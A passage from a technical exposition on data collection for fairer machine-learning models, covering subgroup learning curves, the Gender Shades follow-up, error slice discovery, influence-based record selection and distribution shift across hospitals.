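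The fitted curves differed widely between datasets. With the photographs, τ was close to zero, so adding pictures of vehicles barely improved accuracy on animals. The total number of records mattered more with the book reviews, the course data and the census data. In the census data, the estimated p was 0.21 for men but only 0.018 for women, so doubling the number of women would reduce the first term by about 1%. The formula for the best share assumes a common p, but this assumption often failed, and many of the estimates were very uncertain.

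A developer also has to know something about the curves before deciding what to collect. Rolf and colleagues tested whether they could learn enough from a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews from each genre. They fitted the curves to the pilot, calculated the split between genres that should give the worse-served genre the lowest error, and used that split to draw new training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews. On average over ten trials, the worse-served genre had lower error than with an even split or population shares, and the average error was no higher.

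However, the recommended splits were unstable, especially for collections much larger than the pilot. For a new set of 5,000 reviews, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost nothing to 4%, depending on which reviews happened to be in the pilot. For 40,000 reviews, eight times the size of the pilot, it ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

The model also assumes that additional records never reduce performance. In the skin data, 7,401 of the 16,965 training images came from one study, SONIC, which contained only benign lesions. Rolf and colleagues measured performance by the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. On images from the other studies, the AUC was 0.890 with the SONIC images in the training set and 0.905 without them.

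### Face analysis after a public audit

The best-known case of targeted collection followed Gender Shades, an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. In May 2017 they tested three companies' commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and they published the results in early 2018, naming the companies. All three services had their highest error rates on darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after each company had released a new version. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups (darker- and lighter-skinned women and men).

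| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 points. For lighter-skinned men it fell by at most 0.3 points, since the services had made few errors on them to begin with. Closing the gap did not require raising any group's error rate. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, whose error rates were 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women and zero for lighter-skinned men. The first audit had not covered these two companies, so it is unknown how much they had improved over the same period.

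This is strong evidence that companies could reduce these errors quickly, but weaker evidence that new data was the reason. IBM and Microsoft both emphasized training data in their announcements, but outsiders do not know what the new training sets contained or how the training methods changed. The tenfold drop in errors that IBM reported for darker-skinned women also depends on which predictions are counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5%, counting only predictions in which its system was at least 99% confident, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%.

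The improvement also covered only one task and the groups the audit had named, not groups that nobody had thought to test. The US standards agency NIST later examined 189 algorithms, including some that decide whether two photographs show the same person. On that task, false positive rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

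Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023), in *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*, isolated the effect of the data for this matching task. They trained three types of model on three public datasets that each sort people into four racial groups. In every experiment, they started with photographs of people from a single group, then added people from one chosen group in steps, retrained the model and measured the AUC for all four groups.

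Adding people from any group raised the AUC for every group. Adding people from the group with the lowest AUC helped that group much more than adding people from other groups, and it narrowed the gaps between groups. The gaps widened when the added people came from the group with the highest AUC, even if the training set had contained nobody from that group. For example, in BUPT, the largest dataset, a model trained without any images labelled Caucasian could already be most accurate on that group, and adding such images to the training set increased the group's lead.

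The group with the fewest records is therefore not always the group with the worst results, so a developer who wants to narrow a gap has to measure performance before collecting more data. A group's own records are also not always the most useful for improving its results. In VMER, one of the other datasets, they were, but in BUPT the images labelled African and Caucasian improved results for the Asian and Indian groups more than those groups' own images did. Hong and colleagues could not explain this. One possible explanation was that faces filled more of the frame in some groups' training photographs, but the pattern remained when they controlled for that.

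The advantage of adding a group's own images rather than other images also shrank as the initial training set grew. The largest of these experiments used images of 5,000 people per group, so the results may not apply to commercial systems, which may learn from billions of photographs.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Records may also cost more for some groups than for others. *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues, 2022) proposes collecting data in small steps and choosing which group to collect from at each one. The developer first weights each group by how much its results matter. At each step, the developer estimates how much spending the next sum of money on each group's records would improve results for everyone, and spends it where the weighted improvement is largest. The developer bases these estimates on how results changed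 over the last few steps, so the method doesn't require knowing the full learning curves.

Cai and colleagues proved that this procedure finds the best allocation for the chosen step size under two conditions. Each group's curve must flatten as records accumulate, and the benefit of a record from one group must not depend on how many records the others have. The second condition holds when each group has its own model. In simulations where it did not hold, the procedure still came very close to the best allocation as the steps became smaller.

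One of their examples is a model that detects deforestation in satellite images of four countries. The budget is 1,000, and an image costs 2 from country 3 and 1 from each of the others. Performance in each country is the square root of a weighted count of images. Images from other countries count 30%, and a country's own images count in full, except in country 2, where they count half.

| Strategy | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Average |
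|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number from each | 19.5 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| In proportion to area | 19.7 | 16.7 | 19.7 | 17.6 | 18.4 |
| Always from the worst-served | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest average | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |

The strategy with the highest average buys 500 images each from countries 1 and 4 and none from the other two. Country 2 does better than when a fifth of the budget is spent on its images, because the money buys more images overall and some of what they contain also applies to country 2. But country 3 does worse, and the difference between the best and worst countries grows from 2.8 to 8.2. Someone who cares most about the worst-served country would choose the third strategy. The procedure finds the cheapest way to reach a goal, and a goal defined as a weighted sum of results doesn't penalize gaps between countries.

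Always collecting from the worst-served group can also waste money. Cai and colleagues simulated a genetic test that predicts a disease, with separate models for people of European and African ancestry. They scored each model by the average benefit per person from treating those it rated as high-risk. They set up the simulation so that the test worked better for people of African ancestry, the opposite of the usual pattern for such tests. As the training data for a group grew from 500 to 5,000 pairs of patients and healthy people, the benefit rose from 1.69 to 2.31 for African ancestry and from 0.16 to 0.45 for European ancestry. The European group was always worse off, so under this strategy all the money went to collecting its data. The last records collected brought almost no improvement, and the same money would have helped the African group far more.

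### When a group's share makes little difference

In some datasets, changing a group's share of the training data hardly affects the results. Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024) found in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* that more representative training data rarely made models fairer, contrary to their expectation. In the Adult census data, varying the shares by race, age or sex changed each group's results very little unless a group was absent or supplied all the records. In data on intensive care patients, some mix of ages gave younger and older patients the same AUC, but for ethnicity and gender, the same group had the higher AUC at every mix. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) also found no reliable link between a group's share and its results when data from other hospitals was added.

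Borza and colleagues attribute this to differences in how hard the groups are to predict. They analysed a model that applies a cutoff to a single score. If s₀ and s₁ measure the noise in the two groups' labels, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of records, then

expected gap in error = √(2/π) × (s₀/√n₀ − s₁/√n₁).

The gap is zero when n₀/n₁ = s₀²/s₁². A group with twice the noise therefore needs four times as many records, whatever its share of the population, and the developer may not be able to find that many. The formula probably understates the problem, because under it the gap vanishes with unlimited data, which leaves out the noise that no number of records can remove.

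When Borza and colleagues made their models of the census data more flexible, by allowing deeper decision trees and more training steps, the gaps between groups generally shrank, whatever the mix of records. Overall accuracy also tended to improve, up to a point. The image classifiers described in the previous section did not consistently benefit from being larger, so a developer would have to test case by case whether a more flexible model helps.

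Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried to predict whether a group's share of the training data will matter. They used four datasets: chest X-rays, skin lesion images, potentially toxic online comments, and handwritten digits coloured red or green. For each, they trained a model on a random part of the data, then retrained its last layer on eleven sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. They then fitted a straight line to the group's accuracy against its share.

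In the three real datasets, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means accuracy rises by 14 percentage points as the group's share of the data rises from 0% to 100%. In the X-ray data, the model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the retraining data included any. In the skin data, the model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the retraining data included none of them.

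Alloula and colleagues checked three common explanations for such differences and found that none consistently predicted the slopes. The first is that groups with few records in the original training data should gain most. However, patients with medical support devices made up less than 20% of the original X-ray data and did not benefit from a larger share. The second is that groups with the worst initial results should gain most, but some of these hardly improved. The third concerns groups in which one label is much more common than the other. Many methods for correcting bias rely on these ideas.

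Their own explanation is the *latent separation hypothesis*. The earlier layers of a neural network turn each image or text into a list of numbers, called its *representation*, and the last layer predicts from those numbers. Suppose that X-rays of sick women and sick men produce nearly the same numbers, and so do X-rays of healthy women and healthy men. Training the last layer on an X-ray of a man then improves its predictions for women as much as training it on an X-ray of a woman would. If the two groups produce different numbers, the model needs examples of both. The hypothesis therefore offers a way to guess whether σ in the formula of Rolf and colleagues is close to zero without training dozens of models.

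To measure separation, Alloula and colleagues used the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two groups assign to any set of representations. It is 0 if the groups are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Their theorem concerns two models with the same fixed representation, whose last layers learned from datasets that differ only in group shares. If the distance between the groups is at most ε for each label, then for either group

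difference in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy.

For example, if ε is 0.02 and the two models differ by 0.01 in overall accuracy, their accuracy for any one group can differ by at most 0.05. Among people with the same label, each model's chance of a correct prediction for a group is within ε of its chance for everyone with that label, so the two models together add at most 2ε to the overall difference. This argument works only if the groups have the same base rate or accuracy gives equal weight to both labels, as it did in the experiments. Otherwise, a model that approves everybody and one that approves nobody could be equally accurate overall but differ greatly in accuracy for one group.

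The theorem guarantees that shares matter little when separation is low, but not that they matter much when separation is high. The evidence that shares matter more at high separation comes from experiments. The model that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even represented red and green digits almost identically, and its accuracy on each colour hardly depended on that colour's share. Digits above and below five were about twice as far apart, and accuracy on either set dropped sharply when that set was missing from the training data. Better-separated groups also had steeper slopes in the real datasets.

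One weakness of this design is that the original training included every group, so even a model given a 0% share of a group had already learned from it. Alloula and colleagues therefore also retrained whole models and trained others from scratch. Separation still predicted how much shares mattered, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93, and the effects were up to ten times larger. When they trained a model to keep the groups' representations closer together, separation fell by about 13% and the accuracy slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00. This is consistent with separation making shares matter more, but the initial slope was so small that the test provides little evidence.

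A practical test used two large radiology models, each trained on more than a million images. The type of X-ray procedure and the angle of view separated the images most, followed by age, ethnicity and gender. As predicted, balancing the retraining data by procedure or view raised the average accuracy across groups by two or three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race did little.

These results came from moving a fixed number of records between groups, so they do not show what happens when a developer adds new records to an existing set. The groups were also broad, so even if the share of non-white patients makes no difference, the share of one ethnic group among them might. Alloula and colleagues warn that developers could misuse such findings to avoid paying for data on marginalized groups. Measuring a group's separation also requires records from that group, and the estimate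 tends to be too high when there are few of them. The smallest group in the skin data had only 60 images.

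## Finding the cases a dataset misses

The experiments on allocation compared groups defined in advance, such as women or older patients. But the cases a dataset misses may share a combination of characteristics that nobody thought to check. A developer can look for these cases by counting the records in each combination, studying the model's mistakes, or estimating how much each possible new record would narrow a gap between groups.

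### Counting combinations

A dataset has good *coverage* if it holds enough records of every relevant combination of characteristics. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) shows how to check this. The developer chooses the attributes that matter and a minimum number of records. A statistical rule of thumb suggests about 30. A *pattern* fixes the values of some attributes and leaves the rest open. Suppose the invented lender has these records and wants at least 30 for every pattern.

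| | Employees | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, owners | 400 | 70 |
| Group A, renters | 200 | 15 |
| Group B, owners | 90 | 8 |
| Group B, renters | 150 | 5 |

Each of the three attributes can take one of two values or be left unspecified, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 patterns. Every pattern that specifies a single attribute has enough records. Of the twelve that specify two, two have too few: self-employed people in group B (13 records) and self-employed renters (20). Three of the eight complete combinations also have too few, but each is a special case of one of those pairs. Asudeh and colleagues therefore list only the *maximal uncovered patterns*, which have too few records although every more general version has enough. In the lender's data, these are the two pairs above.

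With 13 such attributes there are about 1.6 million patterns, so counting them all is slow. Asudeh and colleagues arrange the patterns in a lattice, with the most general at the top and each linked to those that fix one more attribute. Fixing another attribute never raises the count, so once a pattern falls below the minimum count, the search can skip everything below it in the lattice. One of their algorithms moves down the lattice until it reaches an uncovered pattern, climbs to the most general uncovered pattern above it, and rules out everything above and below that one. No algorithm is fast in every case, because some datasets have exponentially many maximal uncovered patterns. A sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes and a minimum count of 50 had several thousand, though fewer than forty of them fixed only two attributes.

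Few developers could fill thousands of holes, so most have to choose a level of detail, such as covering every pair of values, and then find the fewest additions that achieve it. The lender needs 17 more self-employed people from group B and 10 more self-employed renters. Collecting them separately would take 27 records, but 17 self-employed renters from group B would fill both holes. Covering every complete combination as well would take 62 new records. Finding the smallest set of additions is computationally hard in general, so the algorithm repeatedly picks the combination that fits the most patterns still uncovered.

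Asudeh and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS data on 6,889 people, using sex, age, race and marital status. With a minimum count of 10, they found 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which fixed only two attributes. For example, the data contained just two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended more than once. A human expert has to remove combinations that are impossible or very unlikely, such as teenagers with graduate degrees. After Asudeh and colleagues excluded some combinations, the algorithm recommended collecting five kinds of record, including those of widowed Hispanic people aged 20 to 40.

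To test whether adding records for a missing group helps, the researchers set aside 20 of the 100 Hispanic women in the data for testing. They then trained decision trees on everyone else plus 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the remaining Hispanic women. With none, the model was right about fewer than half of the test group. Accuracy on the test group rose as more Hispanic women were added, though more slowly after about 40, while overall accuracy stayed at 76%. The test group was so small that each person counted for five percentage points. When the researchers removed all women of "other" races from the training data, accuracy on that group was 39%, but the same experiment with men of "other" races gave 59%. Leaving out a group reduces accuracy more when its members differ from everyone else, so a developer still has to test how well the model works for them.

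Counting also can't detect gaps in an attribute that nobody recorded. It ignores labels, so 30 borrowers who all repaid would count as good coverage, even though they provide no information about who defaults. A group can also have plenty of records with too few useful facts in them, which may have been the problem with the records of women managers in the Adult data.

### Searching for confident mistakes

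A model's score often shows which predictions are uncertain, and a loan officer can review those applications. That review misses *unknown unknowns*, which are cases the model gets wrong with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats. Colour separates the two perfectly in the training data, so the classifier may confidently label a white dog as a cat.

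The method needs the model's predictions and confidence scores for a set of cases, and a person who can supply the true label for a limited number of them. It doesn't need the training data or the model's internals. The developer picks a class for which false positives are harmful and takes all the cases that the model assigned to that class with high confidence. An algorithm sorts these cases into clusters with similar features and confidence scores, and gives each cluster a short description.

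The search then checks one case from each cluster. After that, it draws each new case from the cluster with the highest score, which is the average benefit of the cluster's checks so far plus a bonus that is larger for clusters with few checks. This is a *multi-armed bandit* method, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines. Each check removes a case from its cluster, so the algorithm gives older results less weight as the cluster empties.

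Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs after removing all non-black dogs and all black cats from the training half. The method could check 20% of the model's confident "cat" predictions. It often checked pictures of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and rarely checked those of white cats. It came closer to the best possible search than three alternatives did: checking cases at random, checking those least like the training data, and checking those the model was least confident about.

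The method assumes that mistakes occur in clusters and that the recorded features can distinguish those clusters. If either assumption is false, the method may do no better than searching at random. A lender can find its mistaken approvals by waiting for defaults, but it would have to lend to some applicants with low scores to find the reliable borrowers it turns away in group B.

### Grouping errors into slices

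An *error slice* is a set of similar cases on which a model does much worse than average. To find slices, a developer needs labelled cases that the model did not see in training, because a neural network may make almost no errors on its training data. A typical method turns each case into a representation, as in the experiments of Alloula and colleagues, and groups cases that have similar representations and similar errors. For example, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) links each case to its nearest neighbours and looks for a set with high error and many links among its members.

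Nobody knows all the failures of a real model, so researchers test these methods on failures they know about. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) used artificial images to train models with blind spots they had chosen. The usual score takes the discovered slice that best matches a known failure and counts how many of the slice's ten most typical cases belong to that failure.

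On a standard set of such tests, the method of Yu and colleagues scored 47% for failures caused by misleading correlations, 61% for rare subgroups and 61% for noisy labels. Domino, an established method that also describes slices in words, scored 36%, 53% and 52%. PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues introduced and found competitive with earlier methods, came last with 26%, 18% and 29%, so a method's ranking evidently depends a great deal on the test.

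Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) obtained higher scores in *CB-SLICE* with a different kind of model, which first predicts concepts people can name, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. The developer can change one concept at a time to see which affect the answer, then group the errors by the concepts that affect it most. In the table, "top ten" is the usual score, and "whole slice" is the share of all cases in the discovered slice that belong to the known failure.

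| Known failures | Domino, top ten | Domino, whole slice | CB-SLICE, top ten | CB-SLICE, whole slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds over water, water birds over land | 62% | 24% | 83% | 76% |
| Blond men, women with heavy makeup | 64% | 53% | 84% | 66% |
| Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 86% | 40% | 91% | 86% |
| Uncommon versions of digit pairs | 41% | 2% | 100% | 95% |

The concepts can also suggest a remedy. If the model gets them right but the answer wrong, the combination was probably rare in training, and more examples of it may help. In one set of photographs, for instance, blond people without big noses made up about 1.5% of the men and about 22% of the women. If the model gets a concept wrong, it has trouble recognizing something in the image. In the digit test, CB-SLICE found that the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2, a failure nobody had planted.

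But these tests gave CB-SLICE a considerable advantage, because the lists of concepts included the causes of the planted failures, which were the backgrounds behind the birds and the colour of the digits. When a developer is looking for an unknown failure, the list may not include its cause.

High scores also do not show how many failures a method missed. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that researchers avoid measuring this because a discovered slice may cover half of a known one or merge two, so it is unclear what counts as found. Slices are also not always separate faults, according to *HiBug2* (2025). After its developers used 20 images to fix one slice, the model also improved on slices that shared a characteristic with it.

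Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on medical data in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays, then divided the test images into 15 discovered groups. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded attributes such as sex, age and race. The share of enlarged hearts that the model detected ranged from 10% to 98% across the discovered groups, compared with 39% to 60% across the groups based on recorded attributes.

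The range is wider partly because the method used the model's own predictions to form the groups. The group with 61% accuracy consisted almost entirely of X-rays the model had labelled positive. A group like that will have few missed cases and many false alarms even if its members have nothing else in common. Other groups were more informative. In one group of mostly heavier men, the model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts, give or take 10 points.

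Recorded attributes could not explain every group. Two groups of patients with tubes or other support devices had similar profiles, but the model detected 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. A developer who can't tell what the patients in the second group have in common doesn't know which X-rays to collect. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also objects that discovered groups may mean little to doctors.

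*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from a controlled test, which added two artificial marks to images and recorded only one of them. Checking the recorded mark missed the larger performance gap that the unrecorded mark caused, but clustering the images without information about either mark revealed it. One of the clusters matched neither mark. Real blind spots may be harder to find. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant details, such as how a machine took the image. If those details cause errors but leave little trace in the network's representation of the image, clustering may miss them.

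### Estimating what a record would change

A developer with a large pool of candidate records could skip the diagnosis and choose those that should narrow the gap most. Balancing the groups does not always achieve this. Hasan and Pradhan (2024), in *Data Acquisition for Improving Model Fairness Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a hiring model with a 35-point gap in demographic parity between men and women. Adding 20% more records, with equal numbers of men and women, reduced the gap to 22 points. A model that started with balanced data had a gap of 27 points, which fell to 15 after balanced additions. In both cases, adding records at random worked just as well.

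*Influence estimates* predict the effect of each record separately. Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, in small steps that reduce a *loss*, a measure of error. The *gradient* of a loss lists how fast it would rise as each parameter increases. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Without Harm*, compute a "fairness loss", a smooth version of a group gap, on a small validation set. If η is the size of a training step, then training on a candidate record changes that loss by approximately

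−η × (gradient of the candidate's loss · gradient of the fairness loss).

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. A similar formula estimates the effect on accuracy. Suppose a model has two parameters, with a fairness gradient of (0.5, 1) and an accuracy gradient of (1, 0). A candidate with gradient (1, 2) gives 2.5 for fairness and 1 for accuracy, so training on it should reduce both the gap and the errors. A candidate with gradient (−2, 3) gives 2 and −2, so it should narrow the gap but add errors.

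The candidate's group appears nowhere in the calculation, so only the people in the validation set need group labels. This is useful where privacy rules prevent a developer from collecting race or gender for everyone. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a model on the labelled records available.
2. Guess a label for each candidate and estimate its effect on fairness and accuracy.
3. Among candidates that should improve both, pay for the true labels of those with the largest effect on fairness.
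4. Repeat the estimate with the true labels, keep the records that still improve both, and continue training on them.

Pang and colleagues tested this on celebrity photographs, the Adult data and COMPAS. The table compares gaps in demographic parity, in percentage points, after they added random or chosen records. The gaps are between men and women for the photographs, younger and older people for Adult, and African Americans and others for COMPAS.

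| Prediction | Gap at the start | Random records | Chosen records | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: young | 19.0 | 15.8 | 10.4 | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| Photographs: big nose | 19.8 | 17.7 | 8.9 | 76.0% | 77.9% |
| Adult: high income | 25.5 | 20.9 | 21.4 | 76.5% | 76.6% |
| COMPAS: reoffending | 33.3 | 30.5 | 29.9 | 68.9% | 69.0% |

Choosing records helped considerably with the photographs, although the results varied by about 6 and 8 points either way over three runs. It made almost no difference to predictions of income and reoffending, which are the most like a lender's. The method may also cost more than the number of added records suggests, because it requires paying for labels on some records that are then discarded.

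In another test on Adult, Pang and colleagues added random records and then trained briefly on the validation set with a penalty for unfairness. This gave a smaller gap in demographic parity than choosing records did (16.1 points against 20.5) and slightly higher accuracy. But when the penalty was aimed at equal opportunity, the gap in that measure was larger than with chosen records (26.6 points against 13.0).

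### Moving the trade-off

For a given dataset, there is a smallest gap that a model can reach at each level of accuracy. These points form a curve called the *Pareto frontier*, along which a developer can narrow the gap only by accepting more errors. Pang and colleagues argue that new data can move the whole curve, so that both the gap and the errors shrink. They support this with an upper limit on a model's average loss in use, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

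loss in use ≤ G × distance + √(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + loss on the training data

Here n is the number of training records and G is a bound on the loss for any kind of case. The distance is the sum of the differences between each kind of case's share of the training data and its share of the cases in use. Quadrupling the data halves the middle term. But if a minority makes up 10% of the cases in use, raising its share of the training data from 10% to 50% increases the distance from 0 to 0.8.

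A second limit applies to the difference between one group's loss and everyone's. It grows with the same distance between the training data and the cases in use, and also with the difference between the group's training data and the training data as a whole. Adding records that resemble the group's reduces that difference but may increase the distance. Pang and colleagues therefore look for additions that narrow the gap in loss without making the training data too unlike the cases in use, and they screen candidates for accuracy to avoid harmful shifts.

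The argument shows that both can improve, but not that any particular addition will improve them, because lowering an upper limit on the loss does not necessarily lower the loss itself. More records also cannot remove the noise that Chen and colleagues described, and that noise limits how far the curve can move.

Choosing records only to reduce the gap can create new problems. Hasan and Pradhan compared several ways of choosing records to improve demographic parity on six datasets. Always adding the records with the highest estimated influence often left the model favouring the other group. It also reduced a standard model's accuracy from 77% to 56% in predicting income from newer census data, and from 65% to 47% in predicting public health insurance.

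Their own method, DataSift, sorts the pool into clusters and uses a bandit algorithm to choose between them, much like the search for unknown unknowns. It adds a batch of records only if the gap shrinks. A version that also ranked records by influence within each cluster brought the gap close to zero on most of the datasets, using at most half the budget. Its accuracy was 75% for income and 68% for health insurance. However, Hasan and Pradhan used the same test records to accept or reject batches and to report the final gaps, so the gaps would probably be larger for new people. They also deliberately started with training sets that produced biased models, which left more room for improvement.

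Suppose the lender's model fails for seasonal workers. Counting will show that they are underrepresented only if the lender's files record seasonal work. A search through errors needs some seasonal workers whose outcomes are known. Influence estimates need seasonal workers in the validation set, because otherwise the estimates don't count a record's benefit to them. When Pang and colleagues cut their validation set for photographs to a fifth, or about 400 images, some gaps shrank, but the gap in equal opportunity grew from 3.1 to 5.7 points for smiling and from 12.9 to 30.0 for big noses. In a validation set of 400, a group that makes up 1% of the population would have about four members.

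## Matching training data to the place and time of use

A dataset can cover every kind of person and still come from the wrong place. Suppose the invented lender has lent only in a city and now opens a branch in a mining town. A *distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the cases it is used on. In a *covariate shift*, the mix of facts on file is different, such as when the town's applicants are younger. In a *concept shift*, the same facts predict different outcomes. For example, ten years with one employer may be a good sign in the city and a bad one in a town whose only mine is about to close.

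A group's base rate, its share of positives, can also change. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that if the group's positives and negatives each keep the same characteristics, some measures of fairness stay the same and others can drift, even though the model has not changed. In the city, 60% of group B would repay, and the lender approves 60% of those people and 10% of the rest. If only 40% would repay in the town, those two approval rates stay the same, so the gaps in equalized odds do not change. But the lender now approves 30 people in 100 from group B instead of 40, and 80% of them repay instead of 90%. The gap in demographic parity grows, and the scores are no longer calibrated.

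Even error rates can shift when other things change too. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026), two standard methods kept a gap between groups within a limit in models of Californians' incomes, but the gap exceeded that limit in all 11 other states tested.

### Why more data can increase the error

The new branch has few past loans, so the lender may want to add loans from the city. Suppose it wants to estimate the town's repayment rate, which is really 60%. The table shows the estimate's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) in percentage points.

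| Town loans | City loans | City's repayment rate | Error, town only | Error, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 63% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 900 | 70% | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 63% | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Adding the city's loans reduces the error due to chance by enlarging the sample, but it also moves the estimate nine tenths of the way towards the city's rate. With 100 town loans, adding the city's loans improves the estimate if the two rates differ by less than about 5 points. With 1,000 town loans, the chance error is already so small that adding the city's loans makes the estimate worse even if the rates differ by only 3 points.

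The lender can let the city's data partly influence its estimates. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes *partial pooling*, which moves each site's estimate towards a shared value without making all the estimates equal. In theory, full pooling can be best when sites differ little, and partial pooling or separate estimates can be better when they differ more.

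Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, analysed the same conflict for whole datasets. Their developer first uses up a small source that resembles the cases in use, then adds records from a larger source that resembles them less. Suppose a number called the distance measures how much a dataset differs from the cases in use. If distances combine in proportion to the number of records, then

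distance of the training set = (n₁/n) × distance of source 1 + (1 − n₁/n) × distance of source 2

Here n₁ is the number of records from the first source and n is the total. Suppose the first source has 1,000 records at a distance of 0.1 and the second source is at 0.5. Adding records from the second source raises the training set's distance from 0.1 to 0.3 when the total reaches 2,000 records, and to 0.4 when it reaches 4,000.

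For a broad family of distance measures, a mixture's distance from the cases in use is at most the weighted average of its sources' distances. It can be lower because the sources' differences from those cases may partly cancel out. Shen and colleagues proved that adding a source still cannot reduce the distance if the source is further away than the enlarged training set by a wide enough margin. A greater distance raises an upper limit on the model's error but does not necessarily raise the error itself.

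They tested the idea on the census income task of Ding and colleagues. They trained five kinds of model on 4,000 records from South Dakota, then added 12,000 from California and tested the models on South Dakotans. For four kinds of model, overall accuracy fell by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points, and accuracy for the worst-served racial group fell by 2.3 to 3.5 points. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, showed no significant drop. On a test set that mixed people from both states, accuracy generally rose as the data grew, so whether the Californian records did harm depended on where the model would be used. Geographic closeness was a poor guide to which state's records to add, since records from Louisiana helped South Dakota as much as a mixture from nearby states such as Nebraska and Iowa.

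### Choosing among twelve hospitals

In their main experiment, Shen and colleagues trained models to predict which patients would die, using records from the intensive care units of 12 American hospitals. They used 1,500 patients from each hospital for training and 400 for testing. They compared logistic regression (which adds up weighted facts), a method based on decision trees, and a neural network that processes measurements in sequence. They repeated each experiment 25 times with different splits of the data and trained more than 28,000 models in all.

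The performance measure was AUC, which is how reliably a model scores patients who died above those who survived. With logistic regression, adding patients from hospital 443 to the training data raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

A developer who wants to add three of the other 11 hospitals has 165 combinations to choose from, so it would help to know in advance which are promising. Shen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. It gives each record a probability of coming from its own hospital, which is near 0.5 if the hospitals are alike and close to 1 if they are very different. The average probability is the similarity score, so a lower score means greater similarity. Computing it requires few records, since scores based on 100 records had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on 2,000.

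At hospital 199, logistic regression trained on the hospital's own data had an AUC of 0.842. The AUC rose to 0.855 when the researchers added data from the three most similar hospitals, fell to 0.826 when they added data from the three least similar, and stayed at 0.842 when they added a mixture from all the hospitals. These differences are small for a test set of 400 patients, of whom probably only 20 to 40 died. At hospital 443, adding data from the three most similar hospitals also helped most, but the neural network improved slightly even with data from the three least similar.

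Across all pairs of hospitals, the score only weakly predicted the change in AUC from replacing a hospital's own training data with another hospital's. The correlation was about −0.30, so the score accounted for about 9% of the variation. The developer wants to know the effect of adding data rather than replacing it, and the correlation between those two effects was only 0.47.

Demographic summaries predicted the change in AUC no better. The share of Black patients ranged from 1% to 53% across the hospitals, but differences in age, race, sex or death rates did not correlate significantly with the change. The score also selected different hospitals from those a developer might choose by demographics. According to counts in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, 96% of patients at hospital 199 were white. The score ranked a hospital that was 63% white among the three most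 similar to hospital 199, and one that was 90% white among the three least similar. The three most similar hospitals were the same for hospital 443, where fewer than half of the patients were white, so the score may partly measure how typical a hospital's records are.

The effects on fairness were contradictory. The next table shows the results of adding data from the three most similar hospitals. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-served racial groups.

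| | Hospital 443, before | Hospital 443, after | Hospital 199, before | Hospital 199, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 0.583 | 0.833 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| Gap | 0.329 | 0.050 | 0.198 | 0.448 |

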